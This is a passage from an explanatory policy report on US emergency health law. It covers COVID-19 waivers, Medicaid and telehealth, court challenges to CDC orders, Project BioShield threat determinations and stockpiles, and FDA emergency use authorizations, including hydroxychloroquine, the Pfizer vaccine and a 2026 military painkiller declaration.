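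States kept a good deal of control. A hospital needed state approval to use a building not normally used for patients, and its plans had to fit the state's emergency or pandemic plan. Medicare could pay a doctor licensed in another state, but ASPR stresses that each state still decides who may practice there. All 50 states relaxed some of their licensing rules.

The waivers also removed some patient protections. In states with widespread outbreaks, CMS suspended the deadlines for giving patients their medical records and the requirement for written policies on visiting people in COVID-19 isolation. These changes saved staff time when hospitals were short of it, but they were harder to justify in the emergency's second and third years.

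### Medicaid and telehealth

The determination probably had its largest effect through a Medicaid rule that Congress passed in March 2020. The federal government and the states share the cost of Medicaid, and Congress offered to pay an extra 6.2 percentage points of each state's costs if the state stopped removing people from the program, even when their incomes rose too high to qualify. This continuous enrollment rule was originally due to last until the end of the month in which the public health emergency ended (Cubanski, Kates and colleagues, 2023, *What Happens When COVID-19 Emergency Declarations End?*).

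Enrollment in Medicaid and the related children's program rose from 71 million in February 2020 to 94 million in April 2023, according to *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes* (Tolbert and Corallo, 2024). The rule accounts for only part of this increase, because many adults joined during the economic downturn of 2020 and several states widened eligibility.

States began checking eligibility again in April 2023. They removed more than 25 million people, but total enrollment fell by only about 13 million by May 2024 because other people joined or returned. This drop suggests that the rule was responsible for at least half of the growth in enrollment. Some of the people removed may still have been eligible, since states removed 69 percent of them for paperwork or procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form.

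Telehealth grew even faster. Before the pandemic, Medicare paid for video appointments mainly for rural patients, who usually had to travel to a clinic for them. On March 6, 2020, Congress allowed HHS to waive these restrictions under Section 1135. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 1135 Waivers and COVID-19* (2020) notes that the change covered treatment for any condition, not just COVID-19. Congress tied this waiver to Azar's January determination by name and date, so unlike the others, it did not require a presidential declaration.

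GAO's *Medicare Telehealth* (2022) found that Medicare patients used about 5 million telehealth services from April to December 2019 and more than 53 million in the same months of 2020. In five states that GAO studied, telehealth under Medicaid rose from 2.1 million services to 32.5 million in a year. Much of this replaced in-person appointments. Medicare patients' use of in-person services fell by 25 percent, but their use of all services fell by 14 percent, so the waivers made up for part of the missed care. The benefits were uneven, as urban providers delivered a larger share of their services by telehealth than rural ones did.

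### Quarantines, evictions and lockdowns

The White House said in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2023) that the COVID-19 emergency declarations did not require masks or vaccines, close schools or businesses, or restrict individual conduct in any way, though many people believed they authorized lockdowns and mandates. Those measures relied on powers from other laws, and courts treated those powers very differently.

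The federal power to quarantine comes from Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act, which lets HHS make rules to stop disease from entering the country or spreading between states. HHS has delegated this power to CDC. Officials can detain people only for diseases that the President has listed by executive order, and the list already covered severe acute respiratory syndromes before COVID-19 appeared. On January 31, 2020, CDC ordered a 14-day quarantine at a California air base for 195 people who had been evacuated from Wuhan. It was the first federal quarantine order in more than 50 years. Azar made his public health emergency determination the same day, which may have encouraged the mistaken belief that the quarantine depended on it.

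In September 2020 CDC used Section 361 much more ambitiously, banning landlords from evicting many tenants who could not pay rent, because people who lost their homes might move in with others and spread the virus. The Supreme Court blocked the ban 6–3 in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021). Section 361 begins with a broad power to make necessary rules, then gives examples such as inspection, fumigation and pest extermination. The majority thought the examples limited the power to measures that act directly on the disease. It warned that CDC's reading would also let the agency order free grocery deliveries or free internet service for people at home. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the opening words covered the ban and that Congress would have said so if it had meant to exclude such measures.

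CDC also relied on Section 361 to require masks for passengers on planes, trains and buses. In April 2022 a federal judge in Florida struck the rule down. She interpreted "sanitation", another of the examples in the section, to mean cleaning something, which a mask does not do. Another judge in the same district upheld the rule less than two weeks later. An appeals court vacated the first ruling in 2023 because the mask order had expired, so whether "sanitation" covers masks remains unsettled.

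CDC had written into the mask order that it would end if the public health emergency did. CDC's border order, known as Title 42, had a similar provision. Officials used that order to expel migrants quickly to limit the spread of the virus. The Congressional Research Service's *Effects of Terminating the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) PHE and NEA Declarations* (2023) explains that the law behind Title 42 requires no emergency declaration, but the order was due to expire with the determination. The public's confusion was understandable, because CDC had used the determination to set an end date for orders it could issue without one.

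That expiry date became important when CDC tried to end the border expulsions. In May 2022 a federal judge in Louisiana blocked the move because CDC had not first asked for public comment. In November another judge, in Washington, D.C., ruled that the policy itself was unlawful. The Supreme Court then kept the policy in place while it considered an appeal by states that wanted the expulsions to continue. The expulsions stopped when the public health emergency expired, and the Court dismissed the case a week later.

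The Biden administration's vaccine requirements rested on workplace and health funding laws. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a Labor Department rule that made large employers require vaccination or regular tests. The department had issued the rule under a law that allows emergency standards when workers face a "grave danger". The majority thought Congress had given the department power over workplace hazards, not over a risk that people also face at home, at school and at sports events. The same day, the Court allowed a vaccine requirement for staff at facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money, because the HHS Secretary may set health and safety conditions on that money.

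Governors and state health officials issued the stay-at-home orders under state law. Early in the pandemic, many judges allowed restrictions by citing *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), in which the Supreme Court upheld a local smallpox vaccination requirement. But in May 2020 Wisconsin's highest court struck down a statewide order because the health secretary had not followed the procedure for making rules. In October Michigan's highest court ruled that the legislature had given the governor too much emergency power. In November the US Supreme Court blocked New York's limits of 10 or 25 people at religious services in some areas, because the state treated many businesses less strictly.

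In most of these cases, the government lost because it had used the wrong law, followed the wrong procedure or treated similar activities differently. Judges could reach those conclusions without disputing that COVID-19 was an emergency. A Section 319 determination would not have given CDC, the Labor Department or a governor the authority that the courts said they lacked.

### Ending the emergency on May 11, 2023

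In September 2022, President Biden said on television that the pandemic was over. Ending the public health emergency then would have been legally simple, but states would have lost their extra Medicaid money within weeks and begun removing millions of people from the program. HHS renewed the determination in October and again in January.

HHS had promised states at least 60 days' notice before ending the emergency, according to the AAMC, which represents medical schools and teaching hospitals. Each renewal lasted 90 days, so if HHS had not given notice about a month into a period, states knew to expect another renewal.

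In December 2022, Congress made the emergency easier to end by separating its largest programs from the determination. It set continuous Medicaid enrollment to end on March 31, 2023, phased out the extra Medicaid money over the rest of that year, and extended Medicare telehealth through 2024. These dates would apply regardless of when the Secretary ended the emergency.

On January 30, 2023, the White House announced that both the public health emergency and the national emergency would end on May 11. House Republicans wanted to end them immediately, and over the next two days the House passed measures to do so. The Office of Management and Budget warned that an immediate end would cause "wide-ranging chaos and uncertainty" in health care. It argued that hospitals and nursing homes would need time to retrain staff and set up new billing, and that states could lose billions of dollars.

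The administration was defending its own timetable, but the warning was credible. A hospital that had moved outpatient services to another building under a waiver could not move them back overnight. But the same argument would have applied a year earlier, and it grew stronger with every renewal as providers built more of their work around temporary rules. If HHS had set end dates for individual waivers after the first wave, fewer providers would have had to change everything at once.

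Secretary Becerra gave governors 90 days' notice on February 9, according to HHS's *COVID-19 Public Health Emergency*. On April 10, Biden signed the measure ending the national emergency, which his administration had earlier opposed. This could have ended the Section 1135 waivers a month early, but the Stafford Act declarations were still in effect and gave HHS a second legal basis for the waivers until May 11, when FEMA planned to close the COVID-19 disaster periods.

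Even specialists had trouble saying which measures would end on May 11. The Congressional Research Service cautioned that a program might depend on the determination, another declaration, available funding or an agency's interpretation of its powers, so members of Congress would have to ask about each program. The Section 1135 waivers ended, as did a 20 percent increase in Medicare's payments for hospital patients with COVID-19 and the requirement that private insurers cover up to eight free home tests a month. Emergency product authorizations and liability protection continued under their own declarations.

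Telehealth has still not returned to the old rules. Congress has repeatedly extended the Medicare waivers, often for short periods, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027*. The waivers expired on January 30, 2026, just before a partial government shutdown, but Congress restored them a few days later, and they now run until the end of 2027. A related waiver that lets hospitals treat seriously ill patients at home runs until September 2030, according to TechTarget's *Telehealth, hospital-at-home waivers get years-long extensions*.

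Congress will eventually have to decide whether to make the telehealth rules permanent, and it lacks some of the evidence it needs. In 2022 GAO recommended that CMS comprehensively assess the quality of the telehealth care that Medicare patients received during the emergency. CMS replied that it had no suitable measure and no budget to develop one, and as of March 2026 it had not changed its position.

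## Project BioShield: finding a threat before any attack

The Project BioShield Act of July 2004 created the material threat determination, which the Secretary of Homeland Security can make without waiting for an outbreak, storm or attack. HHS can then promise to buy medical countermeasures against the agent named in the determination, including those still in development. The Act followed the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Drug companies had little reason to work on such products because hardly anyone catches anthrax naturally and smallpox no longer exists outside laboratories.

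### Two departments and several decisions

Under 42 U.S.C. 247d-6b, the Secretary of Homeland Security must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents "on an ongoing basis" and determine which of them "present a material threat against the United States population sufficient to affect national security". The Secretary consults the HHS Secretary and other agency heads, and must use all relevant intelligence, however highly classified.

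The HHS Secretary must next find that the country needs countermeasures, after assessing how exposure to the agent would affect Americans' health. HHS normally needs both findings before it can consider buying a product with BioShield money, although a product that the FDA has authorized for emergency use can also qualify. HHS must then work out how much the national stockpile needs, whether manufacturers could deliver it within ten years, and whether the product has other buyers.

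None of this requires an emergency. A material threat determination does not expire. The two departments must send Congress a list of all current determinations by March 15 each year and promptly notify four committees of any new one.

A determination has uses besides procurement. HHS's *Emergency Use Authorization Declaration* (2026) lists it among four possible grounds for the emergency use of unapproved products. In 2016 Congress also created a voucher for companies that win approval for a drug or vaccine against a listed agent. The voucher entitled a company to faster FDA review of another product, and could be worth far more to it than the countermeasure itself. Medical devices and tests did not qualify (Inside Government Contracts, 2018).

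### How officials build an attack scenario

The Department of Homeland Security bases its determinations on material threat assessments. Karen Morr, then head of the department's intelligence analysis office, explained them at a July 2005 hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Project BioShield* (2007). For an ordinary threat assessment, her analysts studied a known group's skills, materials and intentions. A material threat assessment, which she called "speculative", was a best estimate of how an adversary might use a particular agent to cause a disaster. It did not depend on a known group or on specific intelligence.

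GAO's *National Preparedness* (2011) describes the steps. Intelligence officials define a plausible attack by terrorists who want to cause as many casualties as possible. Homeland Security then models how many people would be exposed, and to what dose. HHS uses those numbers to calculate how many would fall ill, go to the hospital or die. Its models can account for the weather, differences in people's lung function, and the time needed to detect the attack and hand out medicine. HHS draws on the results to decide which countermeasures it needs and how many doses.

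Mistakes in the scenario can therefore carry over into the order. Morr warned that overestimating terrorists' abilities would inflate the amount of medicine required, and underestimating them would leave the country unprepared. Her colleague John Vitko, who ran the department's biological countermeasures program, told the committee that some key quantities were uncertain by a factor of 10 to 100, including the smallest dose that infects a person and the time a germ stays infectious in air, food or water.

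The assessments also do not estimate the probability that anyone will use the agent. In its comments to GAO, HHS objected to the word "risk" for this reason. Homeland Security estimates probabilities in separate terrorism risk assessments, which compare agents by modeling millions of hypothetical attacks. But Congress did not make a material threat determination depend on those assessments.

The government discloses which agents it has listed but keeps the threat assessments classified, including the attack scenarios and exposure estimates. The HHS Secretary must publish assessments of which countermeasures are available, except for details that would reveal weaknesses in the country's defenses. Officials write the evidence down, unlike with a Section 319 determination, but only people with a security clearance can check it.

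### The agents on the list

Homeland Security had assessed 17 agents or groups of agents by June 2011 and issued determinations for 14, so an assessment doesn't automatically lead to a finding. The table combines several public sources, and most of its dates show only when an agent was first known to be on the list.

| On the list by | Agents |
|---|---|
| July 2005 | Anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin, radiological and nuclear devices |
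| September 22, 2006 | Ebola virus |
| June 2011 | Drug-resistant anthrax, plague, tularemia, typhus, glanders, melioidosis, Junin virus, Marburg virus |
| June 2014 | Volatile nerve agents, three forms of cyanide |

The agents in the 2011 row probably joined the list several years earlier. An HHS plan in the Federal Register (2007) already covered twelve biological agents, the same number GAO counted in 2011. The plan also covered volatile nerve agents, which GAO's list of determinations left out. The Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *The Project BioShield Act* includes both these nerve agents and the cyanides.

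Homeland Security does not appear to have publicly withdrawn any determination. Every agent on GAO's 2011 list was still listed in 2014. In August 2014, during the West African epidemic, HHS relied on the 2006 Ebola finding to allow emergency use of unapproved tests, according to its *Declaration Regarding Emergency Use of In Vitro Diagnostics for Detection of Ebola* (2014). Congress requires a yearly list of "current" determinations, which implies that an agent can be removed, but the law includes no test or procedure for removing one.

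A permanent material threat finding is less troubling than an opioid emergency renewed 35 times, because it does not suspend any rule for ordinary patients and HHS must still justify each purchase. But it can keep the government spending money on an old threat. Vaccines expire, and HHS has to review the stockpile every year and decide whether to replace them.

### Anthrax, from finding to stockpile

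Anthrax was among the first agents to receive a determination. On November 4, 2004, HHS awarded the first BioShield contract to VaxGen, a small California company that had never brought a vaccine to market. VaxGen was to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877.5 million.

VaxGen missed a development milestone, and HHS canceled the contract in December 2006, having paid only $1.5 million. Robert Kadlec, who later ran ASPR, summarizes GAO's investigation in the policy brief *Renewing the Project BioShield Act* (2013). HHS had signed the contract before VaxGen solved basic manufacturing problems, and the timetable would have been unrealistic even for a larger company. Nobody had told VaxGen at the start exactly what data the FDA would need before allowing the vaccine's use in an emergency.

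BioShield contracts protect taxpayers from this kind of failure by leaving most of the risk with the company. Under current law, HHS generally pays on delivery. It can advance up to 10 percent of the contract's value, which the company must repay if it fails. It can also pay 5 percent for each milestone the company reaches, and the company keeps that money. Advance payments of all kinds cannot total more than half the contract's value.

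A guaranteed buyer does little for a company that runs out of money before it has anything to sell. The same month HHS dropped VaxGen, Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an HHS office that pays for the expensive later stages of development and manages BioShield purchases.

HHS had more success with products that were closer to completion. By 2014 it had committed $700 million for 29 million doses of the older, licensed anthrax vaccine, or about $24 a dose. People exposed to anthrax need three doses, so this was enough for fewer than 10 million people. HHS committed another $530 million for 125,000 doses of raxibacumab, an antibody that blocks the anthrax toxin, at more than $4,000 a dose. It also committed $224 million for a second antibody treatment. These commitments totaled $1.454 billion.

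The products go into the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's reserve of emergency medical supplies. States, localities, tribes and territories can request them, and the HHS Secretary decides whether to release them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2023). Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary can act on a "potential" emergency, and so could release them before anyone falls ill.

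By 2005, the government had enough ordinary smallpox vaccine for every American, up from 90,000 ready-to-use doses in 2001. HHS then spent $652 million of BioShield money on 24 million doses of a second vaccine for people whose medical conditions made the first one unsafe. The second vaccine also protects against mpox, an unplanned benefit, and HHS turned to it in the 2022 outbreak. But The New York Times reported that year that about 20 million doses in the stockpile had already expired.

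### The $5.6 billion reserve

Congress gave BioShield far more money than it ever put into the Public Health Emergency Fund. It appropriated $5.593 billion in advance, for use from fiscal year 2004 through 2013, so that companies could count on the money being there when their products were ready. The law authorizing the money limited how much HHS could commit in the early years. It also barred HHS from spending the money on products for natural outbreaks unless they qualified as security countermeasures, the legal term for products eligible for BioShield money.

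HHS committed about $3.3 billion of that sum to countermeasures. Congress took back or redirected the remaining $2.291 billion, about 41 percent:

| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Advanced development of countermeasures | $1,825 million |
| Basic research on infectious disease | $304 million |
| Pandemic flu | $137 million |
| Canceled | $25 million |

Most of this money still went to biodefense, and paying for development made sense after VaxGen. But a company deciding whether to spend ten years on an anthrax drug would have noticed that Congress could shrink the guaranteed fund at any time.

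After 2013, Congress began funding BioShield year by year instead of a decade at a time. It authorized up to $2.8 billion for the next five years but provided only $255 million in 2014, less than half the authorized yearly average. The annual amount has since grown, reaching $825 million in fiscal year 2024. Yearly funding gives Congress more control but makes the government a less predictable customer.

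### What auditors found

At first, members of Congress complained that Homeland Security was too slow. At the 2005 hearing, Representative Bennie Thompson compared the four agents the department had dealt with in the first year with the 60 pathogens that CDC considered dangerous.

Homeland Security had made four determinations by then but had completed only the anthrax assessment, so it had made some of the determinations without the exposure estimates that were supposed to support them. Vitko said the department had "jump-started" the process with agents that experts widely considered the most dangerous. This was reasonable for smallpox, which killed about three in ten of the people it infected.

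A later GAO web page summarizing several audits, *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Radiological Threats*, described the department's overall assessment work as still in its early stages. Without finished assessments, the department could not be sure it was pursuing the right countermeasures.

In 2011 GAO found that neither Homeland Security nor HHS had written procedures for its part of the work. Homeland Security had used at least four different processes to consult other agencies on its 17 assessments. It sometimes skipped workshops to save on travel, and for one assessment it held no workshop or preliminary discussion with HHS. HHS officials said they were generally left out of key decisions, although they had to buy medicines based on the results. They had refused to sign a proposed agreement in 2008, partly because they wanted more say over the assumptions and data. Homeland Security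 promised written procedures by June 2012.

GAO did not check whether the scenarios were realistic, so its findings are more about how officials worked than whether they were right. The process still affects accuracy, though, because HHS employs the doctors and scientists most likely to notice that a scenario assumes an impossible dose or ignores an existing treatment.

Homeland Security made limited use of its own assessments of these threats. By January 2012 it had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 of them, including the terrorism risk assessments, but they had directly informed only 2 of its 12 response plans, according to GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012). HHS relied much more heavily on the material threat assessments.

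The National Academies, which advise the government on science, examined other risk work by the Department of Homeland Security. In 2008, a committee advised against using the department's first biological terrorism risk assessment in its existing form, partly because the model treated terrorists' choices as fixed probabilities, when real attackers would adapt to the country's defenses. In 2010, a second committee urged the department to keep building its own staff of trained risk experts. Neither review covered material threat assessments, but the first shows how hard it would be to add a credible probability to them.

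### Intent and preparation time

One objection to these findings is that they rest on a frightening scenario instead of evidence that anyone intends an attack. If analysts assume that terrorists can obtain a deadly germ, spread it well and choose the worst target, the model will predict many casualties. Years without an attack do not count against the finding, because it never included a prediction of one. Officials can then spend billions of dollars based on classified assumptions.

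Officials did have some evidence of intent. Morr told the committee that al-Qaeda documents found in Afghanistan mentioned plague, anthrax, cholera and tularemia. Kadlec adds that the group had built a laboratory in Kandahar for its anthrax program. But the list leaves out cholera, presumably because clean water and simple treatment prevent most deaths. It also includes glanders and typhus, which Morr did not mention among the germs that interested al-Qaeda.

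Homeland Security's reply is that a lack of intelligence about a threat does not mean there is no threat. The anthrax letters support this. The FBI eventually concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent them, and a study of foreign terrorist groups would not have identified him. (Some experts still dispute the FBI's conclusion.)

Preparation time is the better argument for acting early. Kadlec estimates that a new vaccine or drug can take more than ten years and cost more than $1 billion to develop. Even at the largest companies, only about one candidate in six gets through all three phases of human trials. If the government waited for proof that a group had a weapon, it would have to respond with whatever vaccines and drugs already existed. By contrast, most Section 319 powers are useful within days, so a Secretary can often wait for better evidence with little harm.

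President Obama's biological threats strategy, which Kadlec quotes, put the possible cost of one effective attack at more than $1 trillion. If the anthrax stockpile prevented a tenth of that, it would save $100 billion. By this rough calculation, the $1.454 billion spent on the stockpile would be worthwhile if the chance of such an attack during the products' useful life were above about 1.5 percent. The true threshold is higher because this leaves out the cost of storage and of giving people the drugs. It would also be ten times higher if the stockpile prevented only a hundredth of the damage.

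This calculation needs a probability, which a material threat assessment does not provide. That is acceptable when officials are deciding only which agents deserve attention, because listing an agent costs little by itself, but it is a serious gap when HHS must choose between another million doses of anthrax vaccine and a first treatment for something else. HHS should then also use the terrorism risk assessments, despite their faults, and show Congress how much its choice depends on the estimated chance of attack.

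An early finding also achieves little without money to develop and buy countermeasures. By 2014 HHS had used the original BioShield fund to buy products against anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin, radiation and nerve agents, but not against most of the other agents on the list. When the West African epidemic peaked, Ebola had been designated a material threat for almost eight years but still had no approved vaccine or treatment. Federal agencies had supported research on several candidates, which helped scientists begin trials quickly, but the FDA did not approve an Ebola vaccine until December 2019.

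The list is also less useful against a germ that nobody has named yet. Stewart Simonson, the HHS official in charge of emergency preparedness in 2005, told the committee that the number of agents the country might guard against was "endless". For planning, the government now uses a broader list, ASPR's *PHEMCE Priority Threats*, which combines agents that Homeland Security has found to be material threats with others chosen by the interagency group that coordinates countermeasures. It includes a general entry for "emerging infectious diseases".

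## Emergency use authorization: a chain of separate findings

A material threat determination can also help doctors use a drug, vaccine or test that the FDA has not approved. Companies can normally sell a medical product only after the FDA approves, licenses or clears it (Congressional Research Service, *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA's Related Authorities*, 2018). Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the agency authorize an unapproved product for an emergency, or an approved product for a new use. Congress wrote the section for the military in 2003 and extended it to civilian emergencies in the Project BioShield Act a year later.

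An emergency use authorization (EUA) requires three decisions. First, a cabinet secretary determines that there is an emergency or a threat. The HHS Secretary then declares that circumstances justify emergency use. After that, the FDA can consider individual products and must make separate findings about each.

### The four determinations

Any one of four determinations can start the process, according to the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*. In the table, "listed agent" means a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent.

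| Who decides | What the official must find |
|---|---|
| Secretary of Homeland Security | A domestic emergency, or significant potential for one, involving a heightened risk of attack with a listed agent |
| Secretary of Defense | A military emergency, or significant potential for one, involving a heightened risk to US forces of attack with a listed agent or anything else that poses an imminently life-threatening and specific risk to them |
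| HHS Secretary | A public health emergency, or significant potential for one, that involves a listed agent or a disease it may cause, and that affects or could well affect national security or Americans living abroad |
| Secretary of Homeland Security | A material threat, under the Project BioShield procedure |

None of the four determinations requires an emergency to have begun. Three can be based on a "significant potential" for one, a phrase Congress did not define. The fourth, a material threat determination, depends on a hypothetical attack. The HHS determination also covers natural outbreaks, because a virus is a biological agent.

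Since 2013, the HHS route has required a finding under Section 564 instead of a Section 319 determination. Secretary Azar therefore made a second COVID-19 finding, under Section 564, on February 4, 2020, four days after his Section 319 determination. The White House confused the two in a March 2020 memorandum, reprinted in the U.S. Code, in which President Trump said that Azar had declared the public health emergency on February 4 under Section 564.

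These determinations can last a long time. HHS's July 2024 finding on pandemic flu amended an April 2013 determination about H7N9 bird flu.

### The declaration

The HHS Secretary may respond to a determination by declaring that circumstances justify emergency use of a type of product, such as tests or drugs. Before 2013 the Secretary had to "declare an emergency", and the declaration expired after a year unless renewed. Congress removed that wording and the time limit, so a declaration now usually lasts until the Secretary finds that the circumstances behind it have ended.

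Congress replaced the time limit with a requirement that, once an authorization has lasted more than a year, the Secretary tell the manufacturer in writing what is preventing ordinary approval and what each of them should do about it. HHS must also publish every determination and declaration in the Federal Register.

### What the FDA must find

The HHS Secretary has delegated the product decisions to the FDA. Before it authorizes a product, the agency must conclude that:

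- the agent named in the declaration can cause a serious or life-threatening disease or condition;
- it is reasonable to believe, from all the scientific evidence available, that the product "may be effective" against that disease or condition;
- the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks; and
- there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

"May be effective" is a much lower standard than the standard for new drug approval, which requires substantial evidence, normally from well-controlled trials. Under Section 564, the FDA must consider trial data "if available", so it can authorize a product that nobody has tested in a trial. This makes sense when people are dying and a trial would take a year, but it also means some authorized products will turn out not to work.

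The FDA attaches conditions to each authorization to limit harm. As far as practicable, it must ensure that doctors and patients know the product's emergency status, its risks and how much remains unknown, and that patients know they may refuse it. For an unapproved product, the agency must also set rules for reporting side effects, and it can restrict who distributes the product and who receives it. An authorization does not require anyone to make or use the product.

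The FDA must review each authorization periodically. It can revise or revoke one if the emergency circumstances have ended, if the product no longer meets the criteria, or if "other circumstances" make this appropriate to protect public health or safety. It must publish its reasons for each authorization and revocation.

Since 2016, emergency use authorization has also covered animal medicines. In February 2026 the FDA authorized two drugs for dogs and cats infested with New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living flesh (FDA, 2026).

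### Painkillers for the battlefield, 2026

On July 15, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whom the administration calls the Secretary of War, determined that US forces faced a military emergency or a significant potential for one. His finding, summarized in HHS's *Declaration That Circumstances Exist Justifying an Authorization Pursuant to Section 564* (2026), covers attacks with guns and explosives as well as chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agents. Wounded troops could suffer serious pain, shock or respiratory distress.

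Hegseth could include ordinary weapons because of a 2017 compromise in Congress. The sponsors of a defense bill thought the FDA was too slow, and their bill would have let the Pentagon approve battlefield medical products itself. Senior Republicans on the committees that oversee the FDA objected, according to Citeline's *Battlefield Emergency Use Bill Faces Pushback From US FDA, Authorizing Committees*. Congress left the decision with the FDA but expanded the military determination beyond the listed agents. The FDA authorized freeze-dried plasma for military use in 2018 and a similar powder in 2024. Both are for bleeding casualties where medics cannot keep ordinary plasma cold.

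The 2017 law also gives the HHS Secretary 45 days after a military determination to decide whether to make a declaration. Secretary Kennedy signed the declaration on August 31, 47 days after Hegseth's determination. The deadline fell on a Saturday, and he may have made the decision before he signed. Congress set no penalty for missing the deadline.

Kennedy's declaration was much narrower than Hegseth's determination. It covers only drugs for moderate to severe acute pain, and only those the Pentagon has identified as meeting an unmet military need. It did not authorize any drug. HHS said it would publish a separate notice of any authorization the FDA later issued. The regulatory affairs society RAPS (2026) nevertheless reported that HHS had issued "a broad emergency use authorization".

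One likely candidate is Wafermine, a ketamine wafer that dissolves under the tongue. In February the Pentagon awarded its Singaporean maker, iX Biopharma, $40.95 million for late-stage trials and the work needed to obtain an EUA (BioSpectrum Asia, *Singapore's iX Biopharma secures $41 M contract from US govt*, 2026). The company told investors in September that the declaration cleared the way for its application (iX Biopharma, *US Government Opens Emergency Pathway, Clears Path for Wafermine Application for EUA*, 2026). The wafer was still in development in October (Sampson, *The Pentagon wants ketamine wafers as a battlefield medicine option*, 2026).

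The Pentagon was therefore paying for an emergency authorization five months before anyone had found that an emergency existed. That is defensible, since a drug takes years to develop and troops will need pain relief in any war. But soldiers nearly always face some risk from guns and explosives, so a Defense Secretary could make this determination in almost any year, and it does little to distinguish an emergency from normal military life.

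The FDA's findings are a more serious test. For the wafer, the hardest question will probably be whether medics already have an adequate alternative. They carry other strong painkillers, but opioids can slow breathing and lower blood pressure, which is dangerous for a patient going into shock. For this kind of military emergency, the Secretary of Defense must also request the emergency use, so a company cannot get an authorization without the Pentagon's support.

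Service members may have less choice than civilians about taking an authorized product. A separate law lets the President waive the requirement to tell them they may refuse it, if he finds in writing that telling them would not be in the interests of national security.

### Hydroxychloroquine: 79 days

On March 27, 2020, Azar declared that COVID-19 justified the emergency use of drugs and biological products. The next day, the FDA authorized two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine. Doctors could already prescribe hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, because US law lets them use an approved drug for other conditions. The authorization covered donated supplies in the national stockpile, including a chloroquine product that the FDA had never approved for any disease.

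Two of the findings were easy to make because COVID-19 was clearly serious and no approved treatment existed. The evidence of effectiveness was very weak, and the FDA (2020) called it "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data" in its authorization letter. Laboratory studies suggested that the drugs could stop the virus. A brief report on 100 patients in China claimed improvement over an unspecified control group. A French study found that 20 treated patients cleared the virus faster, but it did not assign treatment at random. The FDA reasoned that patients with less virus might recover better, and doctors knew the drugs' side effects from decades of use.

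President Trump had been promoting hydroxychloroquine for more than a week. He said on March 19 that it could be a "game changer" and soon afterwards called for its immediate use. A 2022 report by the Democratic majority of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis describes messages that reached FDA Commissioner Stephen Hahn, including an email in which the television host Mehmet Oz praised the French results. A White House official forwarded it to Hahn on the morning of the authorization. The messages show pressure, but they don't prove that the FDA would have refused the authorization without it.

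Rick Bright, the BARDA director who formally requested the authorization, later described it as a compromise. In a whistleblower complaint, he alleged that Hahn had wanted to send the drug to pharmacies across the country. Pink Sheet's *Woodcock Said To Have Guided Hydroxychloroquine EUA In ‘Brokered Compromise’* reports that he credited Janet Woodcock, the FDA's head of drug regulation, with helping to prevent broader access. The FDA limited the stockpile drugs to hospital patients who weighed at least 50 kilograms and could not join a clinical trial. If Bright's account is right, the authorization may have prevented wider distribution of the drug.

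The FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, after 79 days. In its memorandum on the decision, the FDA (2020) relied most heavily on RECOVERY, a large British randomized trial. Of 1,542 hospital patients who received hydroxychloroquine, 25.7 percent died within 28 days, compared with 23.5 percent of 3,132 who received usual care. The difference could have been due to chance, but the trial ruled out any meaningful reduction in deaths. A smaller randomized trial found that the drug did not clear the virus any faster. The FDA had also collected 109 reports of serious heart problems in people who took hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine for COVID-19, 25 of them fatal. It could not calculate the risk because it did not know how many people had taken the drugs, and most of the patients in these reports were also taking other medicines that affect heart rhythm.

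One of the FDA's reasons came from a second look at the laboratory studies and did not depend on new patients. Its reviewers found that the case for the drugs rested on the wrong comparison. Scientists had compared the dose that worked in a dish with the total amount of drug in the lungs, much of which is inside cells. The amount left free at the authorized dose was probably far too low to stop the virus. A slower review in March might have caught the error.

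The conditions produced almost no useful evidence. By late May the stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million treatment courses, but BARDA had outcomes for only 1,763 patients. Nobody knew how many courses had reached hospitals. Nearly a third of the reported patients had died, but without a comparison group the FDA couldn't tell whether the drug had helped, harmed or done nothing. The FDA's original letter had postponed outcome reporting until HHS could set up a system.

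The FDA resisted pressure more firmly after the revocation than before the authorization. White House adviser Peter Navarro pressed it to reverse the revocation, and his aide Steven Hatfill drafted a new request, which a Detroit hospital group submitted in July. The FDA refused the request in August. Hahn later told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis that some of his discussions with Navarro had amounted to inappropriate pressure.

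### The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine

The FDA authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine on December 11, 2020, under the same determination, declaration and legal standard it had used for hydroxychloroquine. But it asked for far better evidence for the vaccine, because a vaccine goes to huge numbers of healthy people and even a rare side effect could outweigh its benefits.

The FDA wanted results from a large trial in which at least half the participants had been followed for two months after their last dose. In September it sent this guidance to the White House, which held it up for weeks. Under the two-month rule, no vaccine could be authorized before the November election, and Trump called the guidance "a political move". On October 6 the FDA published the guidance anyway, in an appendix to briefing papers. The White House approved the formal version later that day.

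Officials who objected to the rule had one good argument, that people would die while the FDA waited. But the wait was short, since Pfizer announced its first results on November 9 and applied on November 20, once it had the safety data.

About 43,000 people took part in Pfizer's trial, and half of them received a placebo. Starting a week after the second dose, 162 people in the placebo group developed COVID-19, compared with 8 in the vaccine group, a reduction of about 95 percent. The FDA's outside advisers voted 17–4 in favor of authorization, with one abstention. In August 2021, after longer follow-up, the agency fully approved the vaccine for people aged 16 and over.

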